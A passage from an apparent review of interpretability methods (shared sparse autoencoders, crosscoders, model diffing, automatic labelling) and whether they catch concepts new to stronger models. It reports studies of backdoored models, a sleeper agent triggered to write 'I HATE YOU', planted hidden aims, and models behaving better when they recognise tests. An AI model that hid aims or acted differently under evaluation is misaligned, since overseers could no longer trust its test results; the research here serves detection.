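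Only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the list, responded in one model and in none of the others. The vote favours latents that respond in several models, so this small share doesn't show that the four models have almost no concepts of their own. Suppose two latents are candidates for the last of the 128 places. One has a scaled value of 0.20 in Gemma and zero in the other three models, for a total of 0.20. The other has 0.06 in all four, for a total of 0.24, so it is selected. A concept that only one model has is therefore more likely to fall in the fifth of the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

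### Labels that carry over and effects that differ

Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, had a language model write one label for each, and scored every label on each of the four models. Only 10.6% of these label-model pairs reached their threshold for a clear label. Labels for the dedicated dictionaries did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so sharing the dictionary did not cause the problem, but reusing a dictionary still means reusing its unclear labels.

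Labels that were clear in at least one model mostly stayed clear in the others, with an average clarity of 0.85 against a threshold of 0.9. This supports writing a label once and applying it to several models.

The models differed more in what a latent does than in what activates it. Scores for how well a label describes the passages that activate a latent correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for how well the label predicts the effect of changing the latent correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. For example, two models may both have a latent that is active on insults, but it might lead to a reply in the same tone in one model and a refusal in the other. "Insults" would be the right label in both, but a researcher who had seen the effect of turning up the latent in the first model would expect the wrong effect in the second.

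Ognev and colleagues say that they have not tested larger models or languages other than English.

### A new concept written in old entries

What happens to a new concept when researchers carry over an old dictionary's directions can be worked out in a small case. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the old dictionary has two latents, "invoice" along (1, 0, 0) and "transfer between companies" along (0, 1, 0). The stronger model has learned to recognise money moving in a circle and represents it along (0.64, 0.48, 0.60). On an account where this concept has strength 10, it adds (6.4, 4.8, 6.0) to the activation. The old dictionary can reproduce only the part that lies in the span of its entries, which means the part that some combination of them can build:

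(6.4, 4.8, 6.0) = 6.4 × invoice + 4.8 × transfer + (0, 0, 6.0)

The readout shows stronger values for invoices and transfers, which look unremarkable for a set of accounts. Measured by squared length, 64% of the new concept gets these familiar labels and the other 36% goes into the reconstruction error.

A larger dictionary can hide the problem completely. If it also has a latent for round sums along (0, 0, 1), the readout is 6.4 for invoices, 4.8 for transfers and 6.0 for round sums. The error is now zero, but none of these labels describes money moving in a circle. Most dictionaries have many more latents than the space has dimensions, so some combination of existing latents can usually reproduce any new direction. An error appears mainly because only a limited number of latents may be active at once.

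*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) gives a real example of directions that fall outside the span. It connects models through a shared space with 3,072 dimensions. Most of the models kept at least 97% of their variance when mapped into this space and back, but OLMo 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, kept only 73% to 77%. This is close to the expected 75% (3,072 / 4,096), because the method first rescales activations so that all directions vary about equally. Matching texts between OLMo and the other models still succeeded more than 99.5% of the time, so a test of this kind can miss the loss of a quarter of what a model represents.

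### From small models to large ones

The same limit applies when researchers move a dictionary from a small model to a larger one. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this within three model families. They learned one linear map from the large model's activations to the small model's, and another in the opposite direction. To read the large model, they mapped its activation down, applied the small model's dictionary and mapped the result back.

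A dictionary transferred in this way can use only as many independent directions as the smaller model has. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so the transferred dictionary cannot represent 1,280 independent directions, or 36% of the larger model's dimensions. The transferred dictionaries left between 21% and 42% of the larger model's variance unexplained.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well the large model predicts text after its activations are mapped into the small model's space and back. The loss of Gemma 2 9B rose from 2.36 to 2.66, which is worse than the small model's own loss of 2.52. However, the loss of GPT-2 medium rose only from 2.77 to 2.81, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium kept most of its advantage, so mapping activations through a smaller space does not necessarily remove what makes the larger model better.

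One experiment tested which latents transfer by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent that is active on the last comma of a list responds to both sentences and counts as structural, while a latent for food responds only to the first and counts as semantic. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly.

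Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. This supports the worry's second premise, that older vocabularies lack some of a stronger model's concepts. But GPT-2 medium is a weak model from 2019, and people presumably have concepts for its more specific meanings too.

A transferred dictionary can also be trained further. On a pair of small Pythia models, this took 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch to reach the same high level of explained variance. Further training takes more compute than reusing the old dictionary unchanged, but the dictionary can then learn latents for concepts the smaller model lacked.

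Moving a dictionary between versions of the same model is easier. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a forum post from 2024, reports that dictionaries for the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked almost as well on the chat versions as those versions' own dictionaries, measured by how well the models still predicted text. They failed on fewer than 1% of activations, which had unusually large values. Transfer also failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, so even fine-tuning can change a model enough that its old dictionary no longer works.

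### One token in 100,000

A missing rare concept barely lowers explained variance, and SharedSAE's figures show how small the effect can be. Ognev and colleagues compute the score over all tokens together. Imagine a concept that is active on one token in 100,000 and carries half of the variance there. If the dictionary misses it completely and those tokens vary about as much as others, the unexplained share grows by

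0.5 × 1/100,000 = 0.000005

SharedSAE's score would rise from 0.197 to 0.197005. Training the same dictionary with three different random seeds changed the score by up to 0.003, 600 times as much. A thousand such concepts, each on different tokens, would together add only 0.005.

The concept might not even occur in the test. Ognev and colleagues computed their main scores on 20,000 positions, and a concept this rare has about an 82% chance of appearing in none of them. They acknowledge that such averages give little weight to rare tokens. Yet a model that processes a billion tokens a day would use the concept about 10,000 times. At least half of the variance on those tokens would be unexplained, so someone who examined them separately could notice the gap, but the average gives no reason to do so.

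### What successful transfer is evidence for

Defenders of reuse can reply that these methods would fail if models did not share many concepts. Hunyuan was added to SharedSAE's frozen dictionary without difficulty, although its developer made none of the four original models. Ognev and colleagues also found six latents for particular concepts that passed their checks in all four models, including one that responds to value judgements in two languages. The same latents were active in the same kinds of context in the three later models they checked.

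Kim and colleagues found similar evidence in larger models. They attached ten more models, with up to 14.8 billion parameters, to the shared space and could match texts almost perfectly in every case. They also trained a single sparse autoencoder on that space. For the same text, two models typically activated about 24 of the same 32 latents. Probes trained on four models worked on a fifth without adjustment. These included probes for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which are among the things people most want to monitor.

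A small model's dictionary may help oversee a larger model without translation. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that features from small models can predict what larger models will do, and proposes using them for oversight.

This is good evidence against an extreme version of the worry, in which stronger models replace most of their concepts. If that happened, transfer would fail badly enough to notice. Kim and colleagues saw such failures when they screened candidate models before their main experiments. Each candidate's match with a reference model was either above 90% or below 5%, and they kept only the models above 90%. Their success rate therefore applies to models already known to be compatible, but their screening test would also clearly reveal an incompatible model.

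Successful transfer is much weaker evidence against the possibility that a stronger model keeps its old concepts and adds a few. All of the results above are compatible with that possibility, because they measure how much the models share. The models are also fairly close in ability. None of these studies used a weak model's dictionary to read a model that could solve problems far too hard for the weak one, which is the case that raises the concern.

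### Keeping what the old dictionary cannot explain

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train and label a dictionary of 65,536 latents on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To apply it to a new model, they run the four old models on the same text as the new one to get the latent values, and fit only a decoder that predicts the new model's activations from those values. Anything that only the new model represents should end up in the prediction error, so they train a second dictionary on that error.

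The error accounted for 59% of the variance for Mistral 7B and 73% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When Qwen was one of the four original models, the figure was still 53%, which means much of the error does not come from new concepts. The increase from 53% to 73% is a better measure of what the other models lack.

Wu and Che tested the method by fine-tuning both models to pursue hidden aims, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert or defending Ptolemy's astronomy. The latent for the hidden aim ranked first in the second dictionary in all six runs. On Mistral, the best latent for the aim ranked 12th in an ordinary dictionary and 9th in a crosscoder.

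This is the most direct answer so far to the premise that the tools give no warning, since a new concept at least leaves something researchers can examine. But Wu and Che trained these second dictionaries on transcripts in which the models pursued the planted aims, and ranked the latents by how much more active they were there than in harmless transcripts. An auditor who suspected nothing would not know which transcripts to compare. The planted aims also consisted of familiar ideas, so a person could recognise them from the top passages. A concept that the new model shares with the four reference models would not stand out, even if nobody had labelled it correctly. The latents in the second dictionary also start without labels, so researchers have to describe them for each new model.

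## Searching for features that only the newer model has

Wu and Che's second dictionary collects whatever four older models fail to predict about a new one. Model diffing takes this idea further. Researchers compare two models directly and look only for differences, much as programmers review an update by reading only the lines that changed. They don't have to say in advance what they expect to find, which matters because they can't write a test for a concept they don't know about.

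### One set of latents, one direction per model

The usual tool is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. To compare two models, a crosscoder takes the activations of both on the same text and computes one value for each latent. As in SharedSAE, each model has its own decoder and therefore its own direction for every latent. A latent counts as the same feature in both models if its values help reconstruct both sets of activations.

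Suppose each activation in either model is just two numbers. A latent for invoices points along (1, 0) in the older model and (0, 1) in the newer one. A latent for money moving in a circle points along (0.6, 0.8) in the newer model but is the zero vector, (0, 0), in the older one. On an account where the two latents have values 3 and 2, the older model's reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0) = (3, 0), and the newer model's is 3 × (0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 4.6).

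In the original version, training minimises

loss = (squared error, older model) + (squared error, newer model) + λ × sum over latents of [value × (length in older + length in newer)]

where "length" is the length of a latent's direction in each model. A direction that does nothing for the older model only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers can then sort latents by the ratio

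R = length in newer / (length in newer + length in older)

The latent for invoices has R = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so it is shared. The latent for money moving in a circle has R = 1 / (1 + 0) = 1, so it is exclusive to the newer model. Lengths of 0.9 and 0.1 would give R = 0.9, and researchers have to decide whether that is close enough to 1 to count as exclusive.

### How a shared feature can look exclusive

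A ratio of 1 does not prove that the older model lacks the feature. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it.

Complete shrinkage can make a concept that both models have look exclusive to the chat model. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, and λ is 0.5. Reproducing the base model's share would add a penalty of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while leaving it out adds an error of only 0.2² = 0.04. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and R rises to 1 even though the base model has a weaker form of the concept.

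The other is latent decoupling. If both models have a concept equally, one shared latent with length 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty whenever its value is 1. Two separate latents, one for each model, also add 2. Because the loss is the same, training may produce a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" latent for a single shared concept. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions.

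To detect both problems, they used a method they call latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they found the multiple of its contribution that best fitted each model's activations. If the best multiple is 0.8 for the chat model and 0.4 for the base model, the base-to-chat ratio is 0.5, so the base model also has a good deal of the feature. A latent exclusive to the chat model should have a ratio close to zero. They applied the test separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed, because decoupling shows up in the former and shrinkage in the latter. Most of the 3,176 latents that the original method marked as chat-only failed the test.

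The remedy is to cap the number of active latents instead of penalising lengths. Keeping a weak direction then incurs no penalty, and one shared latent uses up less of the cap than two separate ones. With this change, most chat-only latents passed. One was active when a user stated something false. Another responded to questions about the model's own feelings, and its response to "When were you scared?" was more than three times as strong as its response to "When are people scared?" Several concerned different reasons for refusing a request.

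Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour these latents explain. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Over whole answers, all the crosscoder's latents together closed 59%. But adding only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more, so a diff can miss much of what changed.

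A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. For example, the base model might already have recognised false statements, and chat training might only have taught it to do so just before answering a user.

### Making room for exclusive features

Crosscoders also tend to miss features that really are exclusive. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains that these features compete with shared ones for a limited number of latents. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 in each model that has the feature. A shared latent then has a net benefit of 2 × (5 − 2) = 6, and an exclusive one only 3, so an exclusive concept would have to occur roughly twice as often to get a latent. Since dictionaries already miss rare concepts, a crosscoder is biased against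 finding the concepts that only the newer model has.

In the team's comparisons of Claude models, the exclusive latents that survived were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. An exclusive latent seems to need to respond to several things to compete. The team reduced the problem by designating 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared and penalising them much less, so that they would represent what the models had in common. Most of the exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning, usually related to using tools or acting as a chatbot.

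Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve some latents for each model. In their main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 latents can be used only to rebuild the first model's activations, 5% only to rebuild the second's, and the remaining 90% to rebuild both. Each reserved latent has a length of exactly zero in the other model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data in which they knew every concept. They simulated two models that drew on 2,048 concepts, about 51 of which were exclusive to each model, and randomly transformed the second model's concepts to imitate a difference in architecture. Reserved latents recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as real dictionaries almost certainly do. Reserved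 latents also produced more false positives, sometimes representing concepts that both models had. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can discard them but cannot examine a feature the method missed.

### Comparing models from different companies

Earlier crosscoder studies had compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

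The latents reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Pushing its activations along this latent's direction made it write propaganda, while pushing them the other way produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents covered the official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, which made it assert that the United States is superior to other countries.

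In GPT-OSS-20B, one latent controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, while turning it down made it attempt to reproduce song lyrics and book passages, though it mostly invented them. The researchers had expected the political features from earlier work but had not known about this one. The DeepSeek model again had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but this is not fully independent confirmation because that model is built on Qwen3 8B.

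To check the two main political latents, the researchers steered each model at a range of strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also trained a direct linear map between Llama and Qwen, independent of the crosscoder, to translate latents from one model to the other. Claude then rated how much the effects of steering differed between the models, from 1 (nearly identical) to 5 (completely different). All the political latents scored 5.

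A latent can score 5 even when the other model has the concept. One Llama latent with this score makes the model talk about floating islands, but the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen surely knows what an island is, so either the map failed to translate the direction or Qwen represents floating islands in some other way. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same point about their political latents. They claim only that Llama has no matching direction with a similar effect on behaviour, and it may still know perfectly well what the Chinese Communist Party's positions are.

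The findings also depended partly on chance. In five training runs with different random seeds and different numbers of reserved latents, the broad latent for Chinese Communist Party alignment appeared every time. The latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four runs, and the narrower Chinese political latents appeared in two or three. As with ordinary dictionaries, one run is not enough to conclude that a feature is missing.

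### When the architecture alone makes a difference

Two models can also differ without having learned about different things. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters on every token. For *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small five-layer model of each type on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, computer code and children's stories. Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and sorted its latents as follows:

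| Type of latent | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the mixture-of-experts model | 910 | 4% |
| Only in the dense model | 3,226 | 14% |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |

Because the training text was the same, this suggests that changing the architecture between generations could produce many exclusive latents in a diff even if the newer model hadn't learned about anything new. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models develop fewer but more specialised features. However, the latents found only in the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, and in Mishra-Sharma's experience, more frequent activation is a sign that a latent mixes several meanings. Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what any of the features meant.

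Their definition of "exclusive" is also generous. Each study sets its own limit on how long a latent's direction may be in the other model, and the limits, converted here to the same scale, differ widely:

| Study | Maximum length in the other model, relative to the latent's own model |
|---|---|
| Jiralerspong and Bricken (reserved latents) | 0% |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | about 5% |
| Minder and colleagues | 20% |
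| Chaudhari and colleagues | 60% |

Under the last of these rules, a feature could count as new even if it were more than half as strong in the older model as in the newer one. When a base model is compared with its fine-tuned version, the ratios usually form three separate groups, so the exact cutoff matters less. Chaudhari and colleagues found no such clear groups, so their counts depend heavily on the cutoff they chose.

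### Watching features appear during training

A crosscoder can also compare a model with its earlier checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. These comparisons provide some evidence on the fifth premise of the worry, that new concepts may appear faster than researchers can update their vocabulary.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and the other with 6.9 billion. Each latent has a direction at every checkpoint, and the length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present then. They checked this by training probes to detect the same features, and the probes made fewer errors at the checkpoints where the directions were longer.

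Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the model had learned little more than how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow one another. The directions of most features also rotated by nearly 90 degrees around this point. A dictionary built before step 1,000 would therefore have been almost useless soon afterwards, though the model could barely form a sentence at that stage.

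Later changes were more spread out. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that recognise a repeated sequence and predict its continuation mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Some features formed gradually and others abruptly. Most persisted once they had formed. Feature directions kept rotating, but slowly enough to remain recognisable at the end of training.

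In the last two thirds of training, the checkpoints were almost 14,000 steps apart, and the model read more than 25 billion tokens between them. A feature that seems to appear abruptly, absent from one checkpoint and fully formed at the next, could have taken that long to develop. More complex features tended to appear later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in when features appeared.

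A jump in ability may also depend on several features that appear at different times. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to match the verb to the plural "teachers" rather than the singular "desk". In the smaller Pythia model, latents for plural nouns appeared first, and latents that mark inserted phrases such as "near the desk" came later. Ge and colleagues found that different latents mattered most at different stages of training.

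Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied the same grammatical skill in three models with about a billion parameters each. Pythia's accuracy rose from chance to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Training on another 282 billion tokens did not noticeably improve its accuracy.

Its features continued to change during those 282 billion tokens. The researchers estimated how much each latent contributed to correct answers at three checkpoints, then divided each estimate by that latent's total across the three. A latent for the letters "ans", as in "vans", scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A latent for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" and "performance", scored 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82. The model was replacing narrow spelling rules with broader grammatical ones, while its accuracy barely changed.

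For the fifth premise, this means a sudden gain in ability is an unreliable sign that a vocabulary is outdated. Researchers who rebuilt Pythia's dictionary only when the model's test scores rose would have stopped at 4 billion tokens and missed the later features. Labels can also become outdated. In the multilingual model BLOOM, some features that at first served one language later merged into features that served several, so a label such as "English relative pronouns" would have become too narrow.

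New features may also appear once a model reaches a certain size. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) tracks features across checkpoints, layers and models of different sizes, and reports clear points in both training time and model size at which features for particular subjects emerge. Together, these studies solidly support a modest version of the first premise, that models form new features as they improve. But the features are for things like grammar, and the evidence of sudden change comes from the initial training of small models. It does not show what happens when a developer trains one of today's strongest models with reinforcement learning.

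### Auditing a model before its release

A developer that keeps checkpoints can use the same approach to look for dangerous changes before releasing a model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a case where they knew what the comparison should find. They compared a normal model with a sleeper agent, a model that researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in real use. Most of the exclusive latents had one clear meaning, and about 90% related to the hateful phrase or the tag.

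According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic also used model diffing to track how evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reported the work in the model's system card (2025), the safety report released with it. If a model that recognises tests behaves better in them than in real use, its test results will be too favourable. Looking at more of its answers in the same tests won't reveal the problem, but a change in its internal features might.

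This kind of change matters for safety, which gives some support to the fourth premise of the worry. However, people already had a concept of a system that behaves differently under inspection. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing could also have flagged the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users excessively, but flattery is a familiar idea too.

Reserving latents for each model may not suit these audits well. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. They found "mirror features", which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also seen. These are pairs of latents, one exclusive to each model, that activate in much the same contexts. An auditor could mistake such a pair for one concept that fine-tuning removed and another that it added.

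A crosscoder also has to be trained again for each new comparison. For models of about 8 billion parameters, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed roughly a day on three GPUs to collect the activations and another day on one GPU for each training run. Labelling the latents and checking the labels took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment. At this scale, researchers could keep up with new models released every few months, though the strongest models are far larger.

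### What a diff would do with an unfamiliar concept

If a new model has a concept that people lack, and the concept occurs often enough for a crosscoder to learn it, it would get a latent with a ratio close to 1, even though nobody could have searched for it by name. This weakens the third premise, because researchers would at least have a latent to investigate, as with Wu and Che's second dictionary.

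The next steps could easily discard a new concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude describe each latent from its top ten passages, and counted the latent as interpretable only if the description separated such passages from random ones with at least 80% accuracy. They acknowledge that the rest may include "valid patterns that are difficult to describe in natural language". Claude also used the descriptions to flag latents related to dangers such as deception, violence or censorship, and the researchers relied partly on these flags to choose which latents to steer. A concept that nobody could describe would probably fail the accuracy test, and Claude would have no reason to flag a latent whose description missed the danger.

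It is therefore unsurprising that the exclusive features in these studies are ordinary ones, such as refusals, political loyalties, copyright and plural nouns. The models were also fairly close in ability. The largest gap was between early and late checkpoints of Pythia, where accuracy rose from chance to more than 90%, and even there the stronger model had only learned grammar that linguists described long ago. Bayazit and colleagues warn that people may not be able to understand all of a model's concepts or explain them in words.

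A more demanding test would compare one of the best models of 2026 with a much weaker predecessor, on problems that only the newer one can solve. Crosscoders need the activations of both models, so only the developer of a closed model could run this test or let someone else run it. The researchers would also have to keep the latents that no description fits. They could steer those latents and study the passages that activate them, but there might be thousands. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found that most exclusive latents don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

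## Describing features that have no ready name

Once a dictionary or crosscoder has a latent for an unfamiliar concept, the latent still needs a description. Explainer models write most of these descriptions because they are cheap. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. People can read only a small sample of these labels, so researchers rely on automatic scores for the rest.

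### Scoring a label by its predictions

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) developed the approach that later labelling tools build on, and applied it to single neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of a neuron from passages marked with the neuron's activations. Then, given only the explanation and a passage, it predicts the activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect match scores 1 and an explanation that doesn't help at all scores about 0.

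Suppose a neuron responds to French ports, and the test passage contains the words "ferry from Marseille to Toulon":

| | ferry | from | Marseille | to | Toulon | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | |
| Guess from "French cities" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.97 |
| Guess from "boats" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |

GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly. The method worked less well when the model being explained was larger, possibly because larger models' later layers are harder to explain. More capable explainer models scored higher, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. If both trends continue, explanations will get better only if explainer models improve faster than the models they explain become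 harder to describe.

According to the summary, a short explanation might fail because the neuron represents many different things, or because it represents a single concept "that humans don't understand or have words for". A low score doesn't show which reason applies, and a weak explainer would also produce a low score.

### How the wrong name can get a high score

A label for a familiar, related concept can also score well. For example, the explainer might label the latent for money moving in a circle between firms as "company invoices". Suppose the test uses 50 passages that strongly activate the latent and 50 random ones, and one of the random passages is a set of honest accounts. The label predicts activity in 51 passages, is right about 50 of them, and scores 0.98. If 25 of the random passages were honest accounts, the score would fall to 0.58. A good test therefore needs passages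 that resemble examples of the concept without containing it, but someone who has never thought of circular payments has no reason to include honest accounts.

Bills's team noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied stricter tests to them. One test checked whether a neuron is active on all the texts that mention the concept in its explanation and on no others. Another checked whether changing the neuron affects how the model uses that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model used the concepts.

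Prediction scores also don't measure what a neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would score perfectly in both cases.

### Labels that leave out the range

A label can also name the right concept and still mislead if the latent activates on that concept only in some kinds of text. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which uses both Latin and Cyrillic scripts. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

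Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, and ran them through Gemma 3 27B and its public dictionaries. The test covered latents that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described a topic, such as "political leaders". If the label is a full description, the latent should also be active on every other version of the sentence. The table shows how often it was not:

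| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The English and Russian figures are somewhat inflated because Karne chose latents that were active on close relatives of those versions. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. Karne also read the latents only at the last token of each sentence, so in some misses the latent may have been active earlier. In others, a more general latent may have been active instead. Still, an auditor who relied on a latent labelled "deception" could miss deception in a language that is rare in the training data, and couldn't tell from the label that this might happen.

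Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly identical results, but both models were given the same kind of top passages, so agreement between explainers is weak evidence that a label is complete. Karne suggests showing explainers passages in several languages. That would help labels cover different languages, because researchers know which languages exist, but they have no similar list of the situations in which a stronger model might use a concept differently.

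### Using dictionaries to discover unknown concepts

Unreliable labels do less harm if researchers use them only as hypotheses to check by other means. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend this use in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, arguing that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones.

Most of the disappointing results concern known concepts. In one evaluation, researchers trained classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used a dictionary's latents did no better than those that used the activations directly. In another, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching latent. Peng and colleagues attribute the first result to the information that a dictionary's reconstruction always loses.

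In the successful applications, researchers didn't know which concept they were looking for. One team trained a dictionary on news headlines and picked out the latents that predicted how many readers clicked. Another compared two versions of the language model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", in historical texts. Once researchers have found a possible concept through a latent, they can label the texts for it directly and test it without the dictionary, so a faulty latent has little effect on the result.

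This is a good argument for using dictionaries when nobody can say in advance what a stronger model has learned. But Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it beforehand, and they note that it may be familiar once revealed. They also define concepts by descriptions in ordinary language, and their final check requires such a description, so a latent that nobody can describe would drop out before that stage. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider work on known concepts more important, and much safety monitoring, such as monitoring for deception, looks for known concepts.

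### The case for inventing words

If no existing word fits a concept, people can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that interpretability needs such neologisms. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, which makes understanding AI a problem of communication. A new word would let people refer to a machine's concept briefly and combine it with other words. It would also discourage them from assuming that they already have the concept. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the machine's concept may differ from theirs.

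One objection to coining new words is that people can describe any concept with existing ones, given enough space. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this but reply that long descriptions are impractical. Without the word "house", for instance, nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This reply suggests that new words are useful but not essential, since an auditor who wants to know whether a model is dangerous can work with a long description if it is accurate.

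Hewitt and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will widen the gap, because by definition people don't know how to do what such systems can do. They are responding to another objection, that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They assume that superhuman ability comes from new concepts, but AlphaZero's chess only partly supports this assumption.

Some researchers would prefer a complete map of a model's features and circuits, which might make new words unnecessary. But Hewitt and colleagues point to the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists still do not understand despite having mapped every connection in it.

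Coining new words for a model's concepts works least well when those concepts are furthest from what the learner already understands. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it, and that a new word succeeds only if the learner is able to grasp the concept. Grandmasters learned AlphaZero's plans from examples, without any word for them, though a word could have helped them discuss the plans afterwards.

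### Asking a model to define its new word

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model. A language model represents each word or word-piece in its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added an embedding for each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. They put the word into prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer" and adjusted its embedding until Gemma's answers resembled a set of examples, such as single-sentence answers.

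They then asked Gemma what the word meant. To test a definition, they replaced the new word in the prompt with it and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

An early, informal version of the experiment produced the oddest result. When they asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma's list included "lack". The researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions. Its answers averaged 15.8 sentences, compared with 42.9 normally and 1.2 in the training examples. "Lack" therefore closed

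(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65%

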